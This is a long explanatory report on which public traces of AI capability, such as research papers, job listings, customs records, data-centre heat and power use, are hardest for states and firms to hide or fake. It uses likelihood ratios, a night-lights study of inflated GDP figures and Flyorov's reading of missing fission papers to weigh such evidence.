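# Which open-source indicators of AI capability are hardest to suppress or fake

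## What makes a sign of AI capability hard to hide or fake?

Open-source indicators of AI capability are publicly or commercially available traces, such as scientific papers, customs records and satellite photographs of building sites, that outsiders use to estimate how advanced a state's or firm's AI is. Journalists, investors, rival firms, arms-control researchers and intelligence services all rely on them because they can't observe capability directly. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers that its owner can run on private machines without showing it to anyone, and outsiders can't tell from a photograph of the building whether the model is brilliant or mediocre.

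AI capability is hardest to estimate when the state or firm developing it wants outsiders to overestimate or underestimate it. The developer can easily erase some traces of its work, but could erase others only by giving up the project. Signs of capability vary just as widely in how hard they are to fake.

### Six kinds of trace

Researchers publish papers that record their methods, results, co-authors and sometimes the hardware used. Organisations' job advertisements and the career profiles of their staff show which skills they are acquiring. Importers and exporters of chips and other equipment file customs declarations, which data firms in some countries resell.

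The data centres that house AI chips are also built in view of commercial satellites, and often leave planning files. Once running, the chips draw electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Utilities and governments hold most of the meter readings, but anyone can look for substations, power contracts and cooling equipment. Finally, outsiders can test released models for themselves.

Governments can draw on more evidence than private analysts can. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to check compliance with limits on AI development. Five need no consent from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Only some of this evidence is open-source. Energy monitoring as the paper describes it, for instance, uses either grid data obtained through espionage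 or devices that measure grid activity, and a private analyst has neither.

Analysts use a few units to compare these traces. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and analysts measure a training run (the long calculation that produces a model) by its total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (data-centre chips from 2022) that would supply the same computing power. They measure electric power in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts.

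In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each chip has a rated draw of 700 watts, so the chips alone take 7 MW. Servers, network equipment and cooling bring the site to roughly 10 MW or a little more, about the average demand of 8,000 American homes. Each H100 can in theory perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training. If the chips average 40% of that rate, the cluster needs about a month to complete $10^{25}$ FLOP, the approximate size Wasil and colleagues give for the training runs behind the most powerful models of 2024.

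### Looking weaker and looking stronger

An actor that wants to look weaker than it is has to suppress evidence by keeping its real activity from leaving traces that outsiders can read. To look stronger, it has to counterfeit evidence of activity or capability that does not exist.

The clearest case of suppression is a state that has signed an agreement limiting large training runs and intends to break it. Such agreements are still proposals, but researchers have already studied how to verify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm both that known data centres do only what their owners declare and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Open-source indicators are mostly useful for finding hidden sites. The paper classes satellite images and open-source information as less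 robust supplements to six stronger layers of checking, which include security features inside the chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. But its standard is that states should be confident enough to restrain themselves, even against an opponent determined to cheat with thousands of chips over several months. An analyst who only wants to improve on last year's estimate can use weaker evidence.

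A firm may also want to look weaker than it is. If it has found a better training method, rivals who learn of it may copy the method or spend more to catch up. A start-up with a mediocre model, by contrast, wants investors and recruits to think it is near the front, and a state that has fallen behind may hope to deter an adversary by exaggerating its programme.

Real organisations mix the two aims. A company might show its building site to shareholders while saying nothing about what its newest model can do. Hiding a capability may also require faking something else, since a large building with a large power supply needs an explanation. Wasil and colleagues raise the possibility that a data centre could be disguised as another kind of energy-intensive facility.

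An indicator that is hard to hide may still be easy to fake, and vice versa. The owner of an enormous data-centre hall will struggle to keep it off satellite images, but a developer with money and no chips can build an identical shell. Any laboratory can stop publishing at any time, but if it publishes a false breakthrough, other laboratories may try the method and find that it fails.

### Signals, indices and the price of a lie

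*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Robert Jervis, 1970) divides the evidence that states use about one another into signals and indices. A signal is a message that a sender can issue whether or not it is true, such as a minister's announcement that the country leads the world in AI or a company's denial that it is training a large model. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to the fact itself. Heat from a building full of working chips is an index of computing, because the chips cannot run without producing it.

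Biologists make a similar distinction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* defines a signal by its function, which is changing others' behaviour in ways that benefit the signaller. A cue is something an observer can use although the sender typically neither intends it nor gains from it, such as an injured deer's limp to a watching wolf. This distinction rests on purpose, while Jervis's rests on the tie between the evidence and the fact. Both distinctions matter here. Waste heat from a secret cluster is both a cue and an index. A half-empty hall that its owner floodlights for visiting investors is a signal, though it may look like a cue.

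Jervis's definition of an index depends on what observers believe. They choose their indices according to some theory of which signs go with which capabilities, and a concealer who learns the theory can stage the evidence. If analysts judge a site by the cooling units on its roof, a lab that is behind can buy cooling units. The deception then costs as much as the units, which may be little compared with the money raised in an investment round.

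Costly signalling is the idea that a deliberate display can be credible when a dishonest sender could not sustain it. An elk's antlers are the standard example, because a weak elk lacks the strength to keep carrying a huge pair. The display is reliable because it takes a larger share of a weak elk's strength than of a strong one's. Expense alone does not make a display reliable in this way. A data centre is very expensive, but a rich laggard pays about as much for one as a rich leader does. It is therefore good evidence of money, and of chips if the chips are really inside, but weaker evidence of skill in using them, since more computing power does not always mean more capability.

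### Five tests for any trace

These ideas lead to five questions that apply to a journal article as well as to a power line.

1. Is the trace physically necessary to the activity? Training a large model requires chips, electricity and some way to carry off heat. It does not require a journal article. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for this reason, since computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask even when the building is out of sight. They also list underground construction and concealed cooling among the possible evasions. Physics guarantees that the heat exists somewhere, which is less than a guarantee that a satellite will pick it up.

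2. Who keeps the record? A company can edit its own website and a ministry can revise its own statistics. Neither can easily reach into a foreign satellite operator's archive or the customs files of an exporting country.

3. How many independent parties hold a copy? The investigation of the 2020 poisoning of the Russian dissident Alexey Navalny is a good illustration. According to CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat combined leaked telephone metadata, flight records and Navalny's own memory of his travels to identify the Russian agents who had followed him. To stay hidden, the agents' service would have had to control all of those sources, and one agent had switched on his phone near Navalny's hotel on the night of the attack. Independence is what counts: ten newspapers that repeat one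 press release hold a single copy between them. People hold copies too, and Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

4. Is there a substitute that leaves no trace? A laboratory that stops publishing can circulate the same results in internal memos. Customs data have a gap of this sort as well, because a state can make chips at home or fall back on older ones, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The two substitutes are very different in price. A memo costs nothing, while a domestic chip industry takes factories, machines and engineers, all of which leave traces of their own.

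5. Does hiding it slow the project? A concealer will normally take any secrecy that comes free. Secrecy that costs six months is another matter if the point of the project is to get somewhere first. One of the evasions in Wasil and colleagues' review is to keep the organisation small so that fewer people can talk. It would presumably work, but fewer people would also be doing the research.

The tests need some adjustment for fakes. Physical necessity makes a trace hard to suppress, since computing cannot happen without cooling, but it doesn't make the trace hard to fake, since cooling equipment can exist without any computing. The test for a suspected fake is therefore whether the trace could exist without the activity. The tests about record-keepers and independent copies apply unchanged. Someone hiding an activity looks for a substitute that leaves no trace, while someone faking it looks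 for an easy way to imitate the trace. The measure to watch is how much money and talent the imitation takes away from real work.

### How far a trace should move an estimate

Passing the tests makes an indicator hard to manipulate. How much an analyst should learn from seeing it is a further matter, and the likelihood ratio measures that. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false:

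$$LR = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{hypothesis false})}$$

The analyst converts the starting estimate to odds and multiplies them by the ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, however striking it looks.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an analyst sees a 10% chance that a state operates a covert cluster, a group of AI chips whose existence or purpose the owner hides. The analyst then learns that the state's researchers have stopped publishing. The analyst believes this happens in 80% of covert cases but also in 60% of innocent ones, because laboratories often stop publishing for commercial reasons. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would have a covert cluster and 900 would not. Researchers would have stopped publishing in 80 of the first group and 540 of the second. Of those 620 states, 80 have a cluster,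 so the estimate rises from 10% to about 13%.

Suppose instead that the analyst finds a large, unexplained cooling plant, and that such plants turn up in 50% of covert cases and 1% of innocent ones. Then 50 covert states and 9 innocent ones would have such a plant, so the estimate would rise to 85%.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Chance of seeing it if there is a covert cluster | Chance of seeing it if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the analyst sees it | Estimate if the analyst looks and does not see it |
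|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing silence | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 5% |
| Unexplained large cooling plant | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% | 5% |

Silence from researchers accompanies a covert cluster more often than a visible cooling plant does, but it is far weaker evidence, almost entirely because silence is also much more common in innocent cases. A sign that is nearly decisive when present can still be weak evidence when absent. As the last column shows, failing to find a plant lowers the estimate only to 5%, the same as finding that the researchers are publishing normally, because half of all covert clusters in the example have no visible plant.

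Deception can lower the ratio through hiding or counterfeiting. If better hiding cuts the share of covert clusters with a visible plant from 50% to 5%, the ratio drops from 50 to 5, and a sighting supports an estimate of only 36%. Seeing no plant is even less informative, lowering the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. Counterfeiting raises the ratio's denominator. If states without clusters build enough decoys that 10% of them show an unexplained plant, the ratio is again 5 and the estimate again 36%. An industrial building boom could have the same effect without any deception, because it would add sites that outsiders cannot account for.

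All of this is sensitive to the innocent rate, which is usually the number an analyst knows least about. If unexplained plants occur in 3% of innocent cases and not 1%, the 85% becomes 65%. Searching widely makes the trouble worse. An analyst who inspects 50 unrelated innocent sites, each with a 1% chance of looking suspicious, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that does. CSIS makes the general point when it warns that abundant data can be selected or manipulated to support almost any narrative. (Multiplying the ratios of several signs together is legitimate only if the signs are independent, given the hypothesis.)

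Even good evidence has little effect on readers who are unwilling to change their minds. According to the same commentary, Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before October 7, 2023, and an analyst had flagged a training exercise that matched it. The commentary attributes the failure to officials fitting new information to what they already believed. In Bayesian terms, their initial estimate of the probability of an attack was so close to zero that even a large likelihood ratio left it small.

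### A measured case: economic growth seen from space

The numbers in the table are invented, and few measured ones exist for AI concealment. A real case with the same structure comes from economics. Governments report a figure they have reason to inflate, while satellites record a by-product of the activity that the figure is meant to measure.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, with light at night across political systems. This light is a by-product of economic activity and tends to increase as towns, roads and factories do. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The GDP figures came from the World Bank, the brightness data from a series of American military weather satellites, and the ratings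 of political freedom from the organisation Freedom House.

Martinez examined whether light converts into GDP at different rates in democracies and autocracies, without assuming that the rate was known. This rate, an elasticity, is the percentage change in GDP that accompanies a 1% change in light. In a hypothetical example, a 10% increase in light goes with 3% growth in reported GDP among democracies and 4% among otherwise similar autocracies. Either the autocracies get more output from each additional unit of light, or their statisticians are inflating the growth figures.

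The results suggest that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022) that democracies made up only five of the twenty fastest-growing economies of the period in official data, but ten after adjustment.

A gap in elasticities could have innocent causes, and Martinez tested for many of them, including economic structure and level of development. The better argument for manipulation is that the gap widens when governments have more to gain from exaggeration and narrows when they face stronger constraints. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, lists some of the occasions when it widens, including years of low growth, the run-up to elections, and the period after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid.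 Aid can reverse the incentive, because a government has some reason to look weaker while the money depends on being poor. The physical relationship between street lighting and economic output probably wouldn't change at these same times.

The main criticism is that the older satellite series Martinez used measures light crudely, as Gibson (2020) shows in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*. The sensor was designed to observe clouds. It blurred light over at least 25 square kilometres, and its brightness scale stopped at 63, so 77% of the pixels covering London have the same maximum value and Heathrow airport looks no brighter than its surroundings. When Gibson used lights to predict GDP in almost 300 European regions, data from a newer instrument had 80% more predictive power than the older series.

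Even with newer data, lights are much better at comparing places than at following one place through time. Gibson reports that differences in light account for 70% of the differences in GDP between American states, but yearly changes in light account for less than 4% of the variation in yearly growth. This weakness matters for Martinez's claim, which is about growth. Comparing large groups of countries over 22 years can average out much of the random error, but lights can't prove that one government falsified its figure for a single year. Averaging also fails if the errors differ between democracies and autocracies.

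*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (Fiaschi, Parenti and Ricci, 2026) compared newer satellite data on light with local GDP or income in five countries. At the finest scale, local economic activity rises about in proportion to light in Italy and the United States, and roughly so in Brazil. In Indonesia and Kenya it rises much less than proportionally, with an elasticity well below one. Part of the reason is statistical. Activity produces light, but researchers use light to predict activity, so any noise in the light flattens the slope. At the level of single locations, a true elasticity of $\mu$ appears as $\mu(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the share of noise in the total variation. Grouping locations into districts and provinces then pulls the estimate towards one.

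The relationship between light and output therefore depends on where and at what scale it is measured, and a study that compares two sets of countries has to consider this. But the problem may not help defenders of the official statistics. Autocracies are on average poorer than democracies. If poorer countries generally have flatter slopes, as Indonesia and Kenya do here, the bias would shrink Martinez's gap, so it could not have created it. However, Fiaschi and colleagues compare places within countries and use a different satellite, so their five cases cannot settle what happened to national growth rates in 184 countries.

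China shows how far an average can mislead about a single member of the group. People have doubted its official growth figures for years. Li Keqiang, later the premier, told an American ambassador in 2007 that he preferred to watch electricity production, rail freight and bank loans. In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018) used night-time lights to work out how much weight each such series deserves. In a 2017 post on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they explained that bank loans should count six to eight times as much as rail freight, which had been falling partly because the economy was moving towards services. With those weights, growth after 2012 was never appreciably below the official rate and in many years was above it. However, they scaled their index to match official growth before 2012, so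 if the earlier figures were too high, the index is too high as well. Their result is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2015 that the government covered up, but much weaker evidence that the official figures were right all along.

Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating the components of GDP that third parties can check, such as international trade, where the partner country keeps its own records. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, for which no outsider has a matching record. This comparison is less exposed to the complaints about satellites, because the same lights are used for every component of a country's GDP, though autocracies may truly invest in ways that produce less light. The pattern still fits what the tests about record-keepers and independent copies would lead us to expect.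 But outside checks did not stop these governments from overstating total growth, because they put the false numbers into accounts that nobody else kept. An AI developer would have the same reason to inflate its own research spending, say, before a count of imported chips that the exporting country has also logged.

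## What does it mean when researchers stop publishing?

A laboratory's unpublished results are like the government accounts in Martinez's study, because no outsider keeps a matching record. The laboratory alone decides whether to release them, but once it does, it can hardly take them back, since libraries, preprint archives and competitors hold copies. A laboratory can therefore easily stop publishing tomorrow, but outsiders will go on learning from its old papers for years.

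### What a paper gives away

An AI paper also usually lists its authors' employers. Companies publish technical reports on their own websites, usually when they release a new model. Patent applicants describe their inventions in exchange for a temporary legal monopoly.

Analysts can check the numbers in these documents against one another. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that training its main model took $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The cluster of 10,000 H100s described earlier, working at 40% of its theoretical speed on 10 MW, would use about 420,000 kilowatt-hours for the same computation. Older chips or lower utilization could explain the difference, so AI21's two figures are plausible together. A company that invented one would have to invent the other to match. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan,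 Klyman et al., 2025) reports that AI21 disclosed neither figure a year later.

A paper's author list stays useful long after its science is out of date. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper had since left Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. The count comes from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. AlphaFold2 is the laboratory's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

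Paper counts depend on how credit is assigned and which catalogue is used. The Emerging Technology Observatory's dataset, *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, links papers to companies by authors' stated affiliations and gives every company on a paper full credit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each paper among its authors' employers, which lowers the count of generative-AI papers from five leading American companies between January 2020 and March 2025 from 2,157 to 1,527. It also reports that OpenAlex, the open research catalogue it started from, held no papers from Anthropic, one of the five. OpenAlex omits work that companies publish only on their own websites. An analyst who relied on it would have concluded that Anthropic had published nothing, when the company had produced the equivalent of 62 papers.

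Patent data arrives even later. ETO warns that the most recent three years of complete data usually cover a period three to six years ago. ETO stopped updating the dataset in May 2026.

### The price of silence

In the short run, a company that withholds a result loses very little and may keep a lead. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report for China Science Daily, 许 (2026) gives the AI researcher Nur Ahmed's explanation that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. The standard cautionary example is Google's 2017 paper on the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but according to the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody has paid it for them. A secret state project loses even less by not publishing, because it has no customers or investors to impress.

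When a lab publishes less, it gradually becomes harder to recruit researchers, credit their work and correct mistakes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have made DeepMind a less attractive place to work. In mid-2023 it hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two.

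That evidence is weak, because staff also told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Comparing laboratories suggests the opposite. By Strauss and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic each published about a fifteenth as much as Google DeepMind, yet in 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each departure and Anthropic hired 22. Secrecy may put off researchers who joined a laboratory for its openness, but it hasn't stopped well-funded laboratories from growing.

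Researchers at labs that publish little get little public credit for their work. 许 reports that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers in which the company took a leading role. The rest have less to show a future employer, though having worked at a famous lab presumably makes up for some of that.

The harm from uncorrected mistakes is the hardest to measure, since outsiders cannot find errors in work they have not seen. Giving outsiders access may not solve this. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what the people testing their models may publish, because they worry about trade secrets.

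### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The classic inference from missing papers was drawn during the Second World War by Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped to discover spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium atoms without a neutron to trigger it. Nuclear fission had until then been a busy and open subject. The secret *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) could still cite numerous recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible.

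*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that papers on fission stopped appearing at the end of 1940. In 1942 Flyorov searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). He concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

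Flyorov was right that secret programmes existed, but the effect of his letter is uncertain. Linda Hall Library's account says Stalin promptly did as Flyorov suggested, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet leaders also had better evidence than the lack of publications. Kovalchuk and colleagues describe classified intelligence on foreign bomb work arriving from the autumn of 1941, about a year before the order of September 28, 1942 that restarted uranium research.

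Flyorov also couldn't judge from the missing papers how well any project was going. German physicists were as quiet as American ones, but their project began to stall in 1942 and was effectively out of the race by 1943. Missing papers could also raise a false alarm. After the German invasion of June 1941, Igor Kurchatov, who had led nuclear research in Leningrad and later ran the Soviet bomb project, spent months protecting warships from magnetic mines. An American who noticed that Kurchatov's group had gone quiet, and reasoned as Flyorov did, would have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not yet exist.

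### Silence with an innocent explanation

Fission in 1940 was an academic subject with hardly any product to protect, so when researchers in several countries suddenly stopped publishing, their silence needed explaining. AI companies always have a commercial reason not to publish. The metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They found that more than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. Most of these companies are presumably not hiding a breakthrough, and a few may be hiding that they don't have one. In 2015 Ioannidis had pointed out that Theranos, the blood-testing company whose data later proved fraudulent, had no peer-reviewed research. But his AI study does not cover blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies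 prefer to publish.

A fall in publication over time looks more informative than a low level, but it has the same weakness. Page and Heston (2020) wrote *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* for Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used an automatic classifier to count AI papers from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and compared the count with the number of advertisements for research jobs that required machine-learning skills. From 2013 to 2019, the number of papers per year stayed roughly level while the number of advertisements increased more than sevenfold, so papers per advertisement fell by about 86%.

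Page and Heston did not claim to know why. The companies might have chosen to publish less of their research, the research might have become less suitable for publication, or each paper might have needed more work.

The ratio probably also exaggerates the change, because advertisements measure recruitment, while papers come from the whole staff. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 researchers, fills 100 advertised posts in 2013, and fills 100 more each year, reaching 700 in 2019. If nobody leaves, advertisements increase sevenfold but the staff grows only from 1,100 to 3,800. If the number of papers stays constant, output per researcher falls by 71%. Page and Heston used advertisements because they had staff numbers for only two dates, a year apart. Between those dates, the number of machine-learning researchers at the five companies grew by 27%. They showed that companies with more advertisements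 had more researchers at a single date, but this doesn't establish that the two grow at the same rate.

A sudden silence on one subject can still be worth investigating. Suppose a state's universities keep publishing about most of AI but abruptly drop one subject, and that this happens in 40% of covert cases and 5% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so an analyst who began with a 10% probability that the case was covert should move to 47%, compared with only 13% in the earlier example of general silence. The same pattern in a company would be much weaker evidence, because an embargo like DeepMind's applies to exactly the papers with commercial value.

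### How much laboratories disclose now

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that when OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. In 2020 it still described GPT-3's architecture, data and training in detail. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, contrasts that with how little companies now disclose about how they develop AI.

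Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values set during training), the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models.

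Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 items of information that a developer could make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. Part of that fall occurred because the 2025 edition changed many of the items and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies scored in both years, Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. AI21's withdrawn compute and energy figures are clearer evidence of reduced disclosure, because the items themselves stayed the same.

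Paper counts are a weaker signal. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less generative-AI research in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. Secrecy may be one cause, and the lab's shift to building Google's Gemini models is probably another. At five large AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with an industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) likewise found that the share of industry-funded papers had fallen by 14% since 2020. A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer papers, because AI publishing as a whole kept growing.

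A delayed paper is easier to interpret than one that never appears. If a laboratory holds back its papers for six months, its newest publication shows the state of its research at least six months ago. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 80% every six months.

### What gets out anyway

Scientists who want recognition sometimes disclose what their institutions leave out. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, but owners have to submit their results, and China stopped entering its newest machines. In November 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway system that was missing from that month's list. Its paper reported 1.2 exaflops, or $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, on about 42 million processor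 cores. The Top500 test uses more precise arithmetic, so the result can't be used to rank the machine, but it does show that the machine can do at least this much.

A state can also let its scientists publish but restrict who can read their work. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Chinese researchers could still use the material, so the restriction did little harm to domestic science. It also hid less than a publication ban would have, because papers in international journals and at international conferences remained available abroad.

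Outsiders can reconstruct some of what developers leave out. According to Stanford HAI, the research group Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from a developer's hardware, a model's design, or a comparison of its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Ideas are much harder to recover. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen appliances, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Proving that an idea works at large scale takes far more hardware, so secrecy is most complete in the early stages of research.

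The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically reads open scientific literature to help check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. This would mainly catch people who are not hiding, such as researchers who publish banned work out of conviction.

### Padding the record

Anyone who wants to look stronger can cheaply inflate a publication count. Paper mills sell fabricated articles, or places on their author lists, and publishers often notice late. Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals in 2023. Patent totals also respond to official targets and payments. Chinese local governments subsidised filings for years, until the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase the subsidies out.

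Some counting rules can make it easier for an employer to exaggerate how much research it publishes. If one employee coauthors 100 papers, each with nine university scientists, the employer gets credit for 100 papers under ETO's method and about 10 under Strauss and colleagues'.

Even accurate publication totals are a poor guide to who builds the best systems. Stanford HAI reports that China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, but that American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 30. Strauss and colleagues counted 878 papers on generative AI from Carnegie Mellon University and 64 from OpenAI over the same period, but OpenAI's papers received slightly more citations in total.

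A result is much harder to fake when others have enough material to reproduce it. In 许's report, Avijit Ghosh of the model-sharing company Hugging Face says it matters whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights (a trained model's parameters) for others to verify its work, not whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog. Training code is now so rarely released that readers of many impressive technical reports have to trust the developer.

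### The five tests applied

By most of the tests, publication is an easy trace to suppress. A developer can train a model without publishing a paper and can write an internal memo instead. Until release, the only record outside the developer's control is what its staff remember. Secrecy slows a project if it drives researchers away or leaves errors uncorrected, but a laboratory that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers, so it suffers the full disadvantage only when its competitors stop publishing too.

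Counts of papers and patents are easy to inflate, because a developer can produce them without doing useful research or diverting much money or talent from real work. A reproducible result is stronger evidence, since every laboratory that repeats it creates an independent record that the original developer cannot edit. Publications are therefore better evidence of what a developer can do than of what it can't, and a laboratory that has stopped publishing still has to employ the people who would have written the papers.

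## Can hiring and staff movements be hidden?

Recruitment is partly public. Companies advertise vacancies, and their staff list past and present employers on professional networking sites, speak at conferences and publish papers with colleagues.

A job advertisement describes work that a company wants done, sometimes long before a product exists. Profiles show who has joined, who has left and where they went, as in the count of AlphaFold2 authors who had left Google DeepMind. Conference programmes show which specialists still appear in public and who employs them. Co-author networks link people who have written papers together, so an analyst can notice when a whole team changes employer or stops publishing at once.

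The data are worst for the countries that outsiders find hardest to observe. ETO's dataset counts known AI workers at hundreds of companies, but ETO recommends "extreme caution" in its documentation when using workforce figures for companies outside the United States. ETO last updated the figures in late 2024.

### What job listings gave away

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. They found 15 openings at OpenAI for work on a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Together, these suggest a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.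 Two hardware and operations posts in Singapore suggest that OpenAI was preparing to manufacture it. OpenAI could have written vaguer advertisements, but then fewer of the right engineers would have applied.

OpenAI also had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips. Anthropic had none, but it was recruiting lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts and people to oversee data-centre design by outside firms. xAI advertised 27 jobs in human data, the work of producing and labelling examples for training. The other three companies also depend on this work, but they advertised no dedicated labelling jobs because they outsource it or recruit less visibly. The absence of job advertisements is therefore poor evidence that a company isn't doing the work.

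Listings are much less useful for counting people. The 21 chip openings were 3% of OpenAI's total, which implies about 700 listings. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. A company may hire repeatedly from one general advertisement, or it may give up on filling a post. So 21 listings could mean no new chip engineers or 210. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet.

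Employers also differ in how easily they fill vacancies. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, used a large survey of American employers and found that the rate at which employers fill vacancies rises steeply with their growth, falls with their size and varies fourfold across major industries. Twenty advertisements at a fast-growing start-up probably lead to more hires than twenty at a large company that isn't growing, which is another reason to be cautious about the ratio of papers to advertisements.

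Changes in the mix of jobs are easy to misread too. Sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. But a company that doubles its research openings while tripling all others will show a falling research share.

### Advertisements that nobody means to fill

Fake job listings are cheap to post. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) cites an American manufacturer who paid a recruitment site $400 a month for three listings when she needed only one worker. At that price, 60 fake research listings would cost $8,000 a month, probably less than the salary of one good AI engineer.

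Employers do post "ghost jobs", vacancies they do not intend to fill, but the usual figures are weak evidence of how common these are. *Arizona senator warns 'ghost jobs' are warping labor data* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of employers said they had advertised at least one such job during a year. That is a share of employers, not of jobs, so it would include a firm with one ghost job among a thousand real ones. The article also compares 7.6 million American job openings in April 2026 with 5.1 million hires, and concludes that about one in three advertised jobs went unfilled. This doesn't follow, because the official survey counts openings on one day at the end of the month but hires over the whole month. A job that takes three months to fill can therefore appear in three counts of openings and only one count of hires.

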